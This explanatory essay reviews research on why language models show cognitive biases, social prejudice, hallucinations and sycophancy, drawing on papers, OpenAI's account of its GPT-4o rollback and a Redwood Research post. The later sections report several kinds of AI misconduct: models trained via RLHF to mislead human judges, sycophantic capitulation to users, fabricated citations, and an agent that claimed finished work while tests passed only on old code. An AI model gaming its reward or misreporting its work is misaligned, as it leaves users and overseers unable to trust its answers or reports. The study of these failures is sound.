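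*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* reports a finding that simply copying human behavior doesn't explain. When asked to predict how people would choose between gambles, models predicted much more rational choices than people make. If they had accurately learned how people choose, their predictions should have been better. The models may have learned more from what people write about good decisions than from the decisions people make.

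### Or do biases come from limited processing?

Another explanation for models' biases is how they process information. *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) starts from the fact that most language models read from left to right. At each word, the network can use only that word and the earlier ones. The weights it gives them are called attention.

Suppose a network divides its attention equally among the words so far at each step. In a three-word text, the first word gets all the attention at the first step, half at the second and a third at the third, for a total of 1.83. The second word gets a total of 0.83 and the third gets 0.33. Wu and colleagues argue that early information therefore has an inevitable advantage, which would help explain anchoring.

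Their proofs establish less than this. The first proof shows that for some inputs, changing the order of the words changes the output. But it assumes that the output depends on position as well as content, which is nearly the same claim. The proof also doesn't show that the first item must have the most influence on the answer. The second proof shows that an earlier number leaves some trace in the network, but that trace need not pull the estimate towards the number.

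Researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, by placing an irrelevant number in one of eight sentences before a question. Anchoring was weaker the later the number appeared, and an exponential curve accounted for 89% of the variation.

They then asked 289 people to make estimates. When the anchor came before the background information, people's estimates were on average 51% of the way from the anchor to the truth, compared with 68% when it came after. The researchers had used a constant based on earlier anchoring experiments to predict a standardised effect of 0.35 to 0.55. They report 0.52, but the means and standard deviations in the paper imply about 0.8, outside the predicted range. The result supports the idea that order affects people's estimates, but it is weak evidence that people and language models share a single formula.

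If limited effort causes the bias, as in Lieder's account of human anchoring, more reasoning should reduce it. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, another unreviewed preprint, using seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and versions of Qwen3. The models answered 30 questions about management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each question had a neutral version and one designed to trigger the bias. Kraishan varied the limit on reasoning tokens and made 12,350 calls to the models in total.

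The score for each bias runs from −1 to +1, and is positive if the models' answers shifted in the direction typical of people and negative if they shifted the opposite way. On an 11-point scale, a score of 0.1 is a shift of one point.

| Bias | Typical human tendency | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimating too close to a number just seen | +0.163 |
| Availability | Overrating the chance of things that come easily to mind | −0.035 |
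| Escalation of commitment | Sticking with a failing plan because of past investment | −0.070 |
| Confirmation bias | Favouring evidence for an existing belief | −0.139 |
| Framing | Choosing differently when the wording stresses gains or losses | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | Giving losses more weight than gains | −0.586 |

Only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable. The loss aversion score is larger, but the five questions gave very different results.

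Models with reasoning were no less biased than similar models without it. Their biases were 0.031 larger on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No model's biases reliably shrank as it used more tokens. Asking models to repeat the numbers in the question before answering slightly reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but with so few questions, this could also be due to chance.

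The test covered a narrow range of reasoning lengths. Claude used at most about 620 tokens on average, even with a limit of 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used more than 1,000 at every setting, so the study provides little evidence about how they perform when they reason only briefly. More reasoning can help on other problems. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* reports that models choose between gambles almost entirely rationally when they reason step by step, but not when they answer immediately. A model can calculate the expected value of a gamble, but not of many management decisions.

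These results are hard to explain if models simply copy human patterns, since all six biases should then run in the human direction. Kraishan suggests that post-training may have pushed models past neutral, for example by rewarding answers that sound rational, but did not test this. Anchoring is easier to reconcile with either explanation, because the earlier number remains in the text however long the model reasons, and people's writing also contains many anchored estimates.

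### Are social prejudices part of the design?

Resnik (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that harmful social biases follow from the way developers build these models. He considers three statements about nurses in the United States: a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue clothing at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion.

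The first is part of what "nurse" means, while the other two just happen to be true now. Using work clothes to guess who is a nurse is usually harmless, but assuming at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit would be offensive. Resnik argues that pretraining gives a model no basis for distinguishing these cases, because all three are just patterns in text that help it predict the next word.

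The problem is that the model uses a statistic to judge an individual. Comparing the model's beliefs with the facts would not reveal this either, because the statement about dresses is statistically true.

Resnik doubts that post-training can solve the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a relatively small group of people with their own biases judges the answers, and ideas about what is offensive change. Developers also usually penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained state, because otherwise it may lose useful abilities or produce nonsense that scores well. He cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models could describe African Americans positively when asked directly and still show prejudice against speakers of their dialect.

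He would prefer models that represent a word's stable meaning separately from the associations it has picked up, but he doesn't offer a worked-out design.

Resnik also answers objections from reviewers and colleagues. One is that he hasn't proved that models fail to learn the distinction. He accepts this but thinks that his argument puts the burden of proof on those who say models do learn it, and that a model's own answers are not enough evidence. One reviewer pointed out that the conclusion holds only under his assumptions, for example that developers train one general-purpose model on a huge and largely unselected body of text. Resnik agrees that his conclusion could change if the technology does.

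The objection about learning the distinction is stronger than he allows. Internet text contains both stereotypes and people's complaints about them. A party guest might mistake a surgeon for a nurse because she is wearing a dress. To predict what someone will say next, a model has to learn that people find this mistake insulting. Training on next-word prediction therefore pushes a model somewhat toward representing which assumptions people object to.

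Resnik grants that models can describe the difference between acceptable and unacceptable assumptions, but he doubts that this stops them from making the unacceptable ones. Researchers can test whether post-training can get a model to apply what it has learned in every situation. They would have to look for prejudice where developers had not specifically trained the model to avoid it, as Hofmann and colleagues did with dialect.

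## Is a confident falsehood an error by the standard of training?

Next-word prediction may also help explain why chatbots confidently state falsehoods, called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

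The three dates differ, so the choice of date is mostly variance. The systematic error is that the model gave a date every time when it should have said it didn't know.

The same four researchers published a revised version of this work in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that such errors arise because models learn from a limited amount of text, and persist because most tests give no credit for abstaining.

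### Writing true statements and recognising them

One might expect a model trained only on true statements to produce only true statements. To show why it doesn't, Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks, writing a statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the judging, because it gives every statement a probability. A statement counts as "valid" if its probability is above a threshold, which they set at 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements. The judge's test consists half of statements drawn from the training text, which are all true, and half of false statements chosen at random. They prove that:

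error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual share of the text.

Suppose the text always gives the true birthday of a woman called Ada, but the model has never seen the date and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the model judges every date invalid. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so its error rate in judging is ½. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. By the formula, the model will write a false date at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the time. If it picks dates according to its probabilities, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

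The 2 in the formula comes from how the test is built. True statements make up only half of the test, so each one that the model wrongly rejects counts half as much there as in the text. Most of the probability that the model should have given to those statements goes to false ones instead, because there are so many of them. A false statement that the model wrongly accepts also counts at least twice as much in its writing as in the test.

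A model that always writes "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and the formula accounts for this through δ. If the text always gives Ada's birthday, this model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the text. Then δ is 1, and the formula no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave its high-probability statements a total probability of 60% when they made up 70% of the text, scaling their probabilities up would lower the log loss, and training would tend to make such an obvious improvement. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between probabilities and actual frequencies. The frequencies here are how often statements occur in the text. A model can have a small δ while knowing almost nothing. For example, a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of 0.

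The theorem therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining, and later training can break the link by making a model abstain. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala cites OpenAI results in which post-training reduced both hallucination and calibration. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, and that abstaining can be easier for a small model. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how likely it is to be right.

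### Facts that appear only once

Pretrained models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by seeing it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays the model hasn't seen using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, including 20 species seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species.

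"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The errors need not be on the facts that appear once, since the model may have memorised those. The number of such facts indicates how many others the model has never seen.

The 20% is a share of mentions, which can differ greatly from a share of people. Suppose a text mentions eight celebrities' birthdays ten times each and 20 other people's once each. Those 20 people account for 20% of the 100 mentions but are 71% of the people. The 20% error rate also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them. If users ask mostly about celebrities, the error rate will be lower.

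The full formula also subtracts some correction terms. If *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once and *N* is the number of examples, then with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With *s* at 20%, δ at 0 and a million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8%. It rises to 18% with 100 million examples, and with 10,000 the formula gives no guarantee. The simple version of the rule is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections of facts.

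The formula mostly fits experience. Models seldom get national capitals wrong, because the training text mentions each one many times, and Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely support the link between errors, one-off facts and calibration. References to books and articles fit less well. Web pages, CVs and other publications usually mention a work several times, so few references should be one-offs, yet models have often invented them. The formula allows for this, because it gives only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

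"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that an unsuitable model can cause errors even when there is a clear pattern to learn. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model can use only the words "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two beginnings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

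### What pretraining scores

Pretraining scores the probabilities that a model gives to the words in the training text. Because it never scores an answer that the model writes itself, it does not reward the model for giving a false birthday.

If Ada's birthday could be any date, a model that gives each one a probability of 1/365 has a log loss of 5.9. If it instead gives 90% to one date, picked at random, and divides the remaining 10% among the others, its average loss rises to about 8.2. Pretraining therefore discourages confidence in a date without evidence for it. The confidence appears later, when a program picks one of the 365 dates and the chatbot writes "Ada was born on 9 May" without indicating that the date had a probability of 1/365.

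The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a learner that memorises every birthday it has seen. For anyone else, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise spreads its probability evenly over all the dates. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated in the sense the theorem requires, and its error rate is close to the minimum the formula allows, but nearly every date it gives for an unfamiliar person is false.

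A perfect predictor with unlimited error-free text would not make these errors, because it would see every birthday and put all its probability on the true date. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and add in the 2025 version that matching the text this well would take a prohibitive amount of data. So a model that predicts as well as limited text allows will still produce false birthdays, but the objective itself doesn't favour them. Adding Ada's birthday to the text would both lower the loss and correct the error.

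Falsehoods that people often repeat, by contrast, do serve the pretraining objective. If 30% of the web pages that name the capital of Australia say "Sydney", a perfect predictor will give "Sydney" a probability of 30%, however many pages it sees. TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. Kalai and colleagues exclude them from their proofs by assuming error-free text, and expect error rates to be higher without that assumption.

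### Why guessing pays on most tests

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but many scoring rules discourage it. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can only help. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and abstaining earns 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is more than zero when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, so the model should answer only if *p* is above the threshold

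*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3, and 90% with a penalty of 9. The flood siren's threshold came from the same reasoning. A test can also set a threshold of *t* by giving a fraction *t* of a point for abstaining and not penalizing errors. For a 75% threshold, it can either deduct 3 points for a wrong answer or award 0.75 for "I don't know". Either rule gives the model a reason to abstain, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that neither ensures that the model knows how likely it is to be right.

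The choice of rule can decide which model looks better. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions of a test called SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. Telling both models to guess whenever they were unsure also put GPT-5-mini ahead, raising its accuracy to 21.8% and leaving o4-mini's at 20.2%.

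Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under its marking guide, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 points out of 10, less than the 5 or 6 that a fair answer containing factual errors could score.

Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores, though not a training objective, act like one because developers use them to choose data, methods and finished models. Kalai and colleagues don't measure how strong this effect is. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models directly on scores for their answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Honesty over Accuracy* that this training usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a guess never does worse than abstaining. By that objective, a false birthday is no worse than "I don't know", and habitually guessing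 is better than habitually abstaining.

### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing tests state their scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large, as students do in exams.

They tried this in February 2026 on all SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave after a consistency check, in which the model answered the question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table shows the average score without and with the check.

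| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers in every model, but it also lowered plain accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check raised every score.

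Under the rule that didn't penalize errors, the researchers changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The rise from 0.71 to 0.73 in the middle column therefore shows only that a second attempt helps a little, since abstaining can't improve accuracy under that rule.

The check also helped when the researchers deducted a point for each wrong answer without telling the models. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. The main reason to state the rule is therefore fairness to the model, since no single penalty suits every situation. For example, a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry.

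With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

The study tested only one simple remedy on short factual questions and used the models' default settings, so the table is not a fair ranking of the four. It counted each answer as correct, wrong or absent, which ignores hedged replies such as "I would guess 1853". Users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. The study also didn't train any models, so it can't show that developers would build more cautious ones if the tests changed.

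Three of the four authors were at OpenAI when they released the 2025 version, and the fourth, Vempala, is at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Blaming the field's tests for much of the problem is convenient for a company that makes the models. Anyone can check the proofs, so this is no reason to doubt them, but the claim about how tests shape models needs independent evidence.

### Do models follow the rule?

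Other researchers have found that models respond much less to stated penalties for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties from 1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong.

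Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models how confident they were. Neither the models' confidence nor their willingness to answer changed much as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. The researchers then decided for the models, accepting an answer only if the stated confidence was above the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this improved the scores of all ten models when penalties were high.

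Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. That seems only partly right for these questions. Even with the threshold enforced, all ten models scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining every time. Their stated confidence was also badly off, differing from their actual accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points on average.

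Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the wording that Kalai and colleagues proposed on 12 versions of four smaller open models. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", this rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

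Abstention that is already above 90% has little room to rise, but raising the threshold also did not increase it without the extra line. Four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points. One version also did the reverse of what the rule required on 40% of the questions, for example by declining to answer at a low threshold and then answering at a higher one.

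These results don't necessarily contradict the *Nature* experiment. Its models were larger than Moon's, and its questions asked for isolated facts, where a model may detect gaps in its knowledge more easily than in a long calculation. But nobody has tested whether these differences explain the results, and Moon's results show that evaluators can't take a high abstention rate as evidence that a model is following the rule.

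If models ignore penalties stated in a question because training taught them always to answer, penalizing wrong answers during training should work better. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on a small model, its wrong answers on logic puzzles fell from about 15% to below 2%.

It is harder to show that existing models hallucinate because of their incentives and not just because they lack knowledge. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that Kalai and colleagues discuss both causes but don't separate them experimentally. He tried to separate them with 900 questions about law, science and medicine, some with well-known sources, some with obscure ones, and some with none. A model is unlikely to be able to produce the right source for questions in the last two groups, but every citation is certain to be fake only in the last group.

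Post-training raised the rate of fake citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not, overall, in models that had only been pretrained. This fits the idea that post-training rewards answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it didn't. He concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven, because post-trained models may just be better at following an instruction to provide citations. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

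### Hallucinations, guesses or bullshit?

Researchers disagree about what to call these errors, partly because each name implies a cause. Kalai and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" but say that it differs fundamentally from the human experience. They define it as a plausible falsehood, and note that others use the word for any statement without a basis in the training text or the prompt. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false but has plenty of support on the web, so it is a hallucination only under the first definition.

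Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) prefer to call such falsehoods "bullshit", which in philosophy means speech produced without concern for the truth. The term describes pretraining fairly well, since the loss depends only on the text. It doesn't describe training that rewards correct answers. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else depends on the truth, although a false answer and no answer both get 0.

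In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares models to students taking an exam. A student who doesn't know who negotiated a treaty could write "John Smith" and would very occasionally be right. Most students are too embarrassed to do this, but a model has no such inhibition. Alexander dislikes the word "hallucination" because it makes an ordinary strategy look like a bizarre malfunction. *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on a computer networking blog, agrees and adds that the word suits AI companies, because people are not usually responsible for their hallucinations.

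Alexander's explanation is right about accuracy tests but wrong about pretraining. He says that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't penalize incorrect ones. Log loss does penalize them, since any probability given to a wrong word leaves less for the right one. Pretraining doesn't, however, penalize the later step of picking one improbable date and stating it as a fact.

He also considered calling the errors lies, because researchers have found activity related to deception inside models that were making things up. He decided against it because the model has no better answer to hide. Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed how much this activity shows. One pointed out that deception would also require many ordinary processes, such as checking spelling, so deception-related activity could never occur alone. Another rejected "confabulation" because it would mean knowing the right answer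 and giving a different one, but noted that psychiatrists use the word differently.

The word "guess" seems to fit the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave, which changed each time and had almost no chance of being right, but it doesn't fit an imitative falsehood well. A model trained on thousands of pages that call Sydney the capital of Australia may give that wrong answer every time and with high probability. A penalty for guessing wouldn't make it abstain if it also estimated that its chance of being right was above the threshold for answering.

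## What if training rewards the wrong answer?

A reward based on people's approval can score a wrong answer above a right one. Tests that score only accuracy never do this, though they do encourage guessing. If a chatbot's raters like to hear that they are right, training may teach it to agree with them even when they are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. It can result from a misspecified objective, which rewards something other than what its designers wanted.

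### When agreeing pays better than being right

Asking people to rate every answer a model gives during training would cost too much, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. If the raters favour answers that agree with them, the reward model will learn to give those answers higher rewards too.

Suppose a user thinks that a bridge opened in 1932 and asks a chatbot to confirm it. The chatbot gives 1934 a 55% chance of being right and 1932 a 40% chance. A correct answer earns 1 point, and agreeing with the user earns an extra 0.2 points on average. Answering "1934" earns 0.55 points on average, while agreeing earns 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. Agreeing scores higher, but if the chatbot's estimates are accurate, it reduces accuracy on such questions from 55% to 40%.

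With this bonus, agreeing has the higher expected reward whenever the chatbot considers its own answer less than 20 percentage points more likely than the user's. If the chatbot gave 1934 a 90% chance and 1932 only 5%, its expected reward would be 0.90 for disagreeing and 0.25 for agreeing. A small bonus therefore favors the less likely answer only when the two probabilities are close, and a larger bonus favors it on more questions.

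This kind of error is easy to miss. If half of the users guess too early a date and half guess too late, a chatbot that agrees with everyone may show no systematic error across all its answers. The error appears only when an evaluator groups the answers by what the user believed.

Agreeing about the bridge is the best response when judged by the training objective, so more training on the same reward would not help, as with the Everest chatbot.

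### What human raters miss

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) studied what people reward when they rate text. One group of online workers gave 900 texts, most of them written by language models, an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score by about 0.95 points, while a factual error lowered it by about 0.35.

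In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. They then compared the factual errors that workers found with the errors they themselves found in a smaller sample.

| Hidden instruction | Texts in which workers found a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
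| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted the most errors in the authoritative texts, where the workers counted the fewest. The workers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned only £0.60 for each pair of texts, so many may not have checked carefully. The researchers' count is also imperfect, because they did it themselves and knew what they expected to find.

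Texts that sounded more assertive tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68). This suggests that training on such scores would make models more assertive, but Hosking and colleagues had only preliminary evidence that it does. Llama 2, a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models with similar scores, but the models also differed in other ways.

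### More convincing but no more correct

Later the same year, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested the effect of training directly by comparing small models before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

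For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbots and one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest available tests. The researchers chose this rule because people who checked programs in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 computing and electronics students ten minutes to judge each program. People earned more money for correct judgements. The last two columns of the table show how often they accepted wrong answers.

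| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and the person judging it cited them as a reason to agree. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read, so people had to rely on their own tests. Their wrong programs could pass every test that a judge wrote, whereas the untrained models' wrong programs usually failed the first. This happened even when the trained model passed a much smaller share of the original dataset's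 tests than the untrained one (26.8% against 58.3%).

The researchers also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the original reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The models were small by the standards of 2024, and people with more time might have caught more errors. But Wen and colleagues point out that the ratings that companies collect often come from untrained users who spend about a minute on each comparison. Naboulsi later found that post-training greatly increased fake citations, which fits the same pattern, although he could not show that the reward was the cause.

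### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also uses "sycophancy" in this broad sense, to mean the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which includes more than agreeing with false statements.

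OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer account OpenAI published on 2 May.

According to that account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

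Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal but 3 points higher on user feedback. If user feedback has 20% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, flattery changes the total by 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so training discourages it. At 30%, the change is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.2, so training encourages it.

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests before release, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The trial's measures of success included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

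The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release if the model behaved badly, even when users' ratings were good.

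OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal. Its account therefore doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from that signal and how much from the other changes.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

More recent models still give in to persistent users. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who holds a false belief, never concedes and brings a new argument every turn. Each conversation ended when the tested model stated the false belief as true, or after 25 turns. The researchers used 100 questions that assume something false about the world and 100 that assume a stereotype. The table leaves out questions that a model got wrong at the start.

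| Model | False facts: gave in within 5 turns | False facts: within 25 turns | Stereotypes: within 5 turns | Stereotypes: within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 64% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 73% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 91% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

These rates can't fall as conversations get longer, because each conversation ends the first time the model gives in. But the size of the increase shows how much a five-turn test would miss.

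The models often gave in while their written reasoning still contained the correct answer. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn. In its reasoning, it had called agreement a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply didn't include one. For the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the cases they analysed. Similarly, the chatbot in the bridge example agrees with the user without changing its estimate of when the bridge opened.

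Few real users would argue for 25 turns without conceding anything, so the percentages don't show how often models give in during ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own. A person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

Other tests give a different impression. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) used a language model to score Gemini models for sycophancy from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 and the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42, but the generation between them scored much worse. Both scores are near the bottom of the scale, although the more sycophantic answers also tended to be less truthful.

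Small details of a test can also matter. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models respond quite differently to a user's questions than to a user's assertions. It also notes that researchers often use automated judges without checking whether people would consider the same answers sycophantic. Changing an answer after an objection can be sensible, since the user may know something that the model doesn't. A test of sycophancy therefore needs questions with known answers, and objections that give no good reason for the model to change its answer.

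### Work that only looks finished

When an AI model works on its own for hours, its user may approve the result without knowing whether it is any good. Ryan Greenblatt describes the consequences in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He says that models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, and that on very hard tasks they often cheat without making this clear.

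He once asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several operations at once. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. The model called this an "additive approach" and only admitted that it hadn't done the conversion when he asked directly.

Greenblatt calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking. He suspects it comes mainly from rewards on tasks that are hard to grade, where silently skipping a difficult part may have scored better than trying and visibly failing. He doesn't think the models have a coherent hidden goal or are deliberately sabotaging the work. A LessWrong commenter on the post also distinguishes this behaviour from scheming.

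His evidence is mostly his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, along with impressions from other users. He acknowledges that he gives models unusually long and difficult tasks, and that some of the failures may come from a lack of ability. He doesn't compare models trained on different rewards, so his explanation is much less well supported than the one Wen and colleagues gave for their small models.

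Anthropic, which makes both models, describes its newer Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model "on essentially every dimension we can measure". Greenblatt guesses that the improvement on problems like those he describes is modest, but he based this on Anthropic's published documents and had not used the model. Both could be right if the problems are worst where they are hardest to measure.

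Other users have had better experiences. In the comments on an earlier post, *It’s really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, one person doubts that models lie to them much. Another suggests that people disagree because developers train models differently for conversation and for long coding tasks, and the models behave differently in each.

Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that the problems will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but he thinks similar problems will very likely persist where even experts struggle to judge the work.

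### Could models be imitating people?

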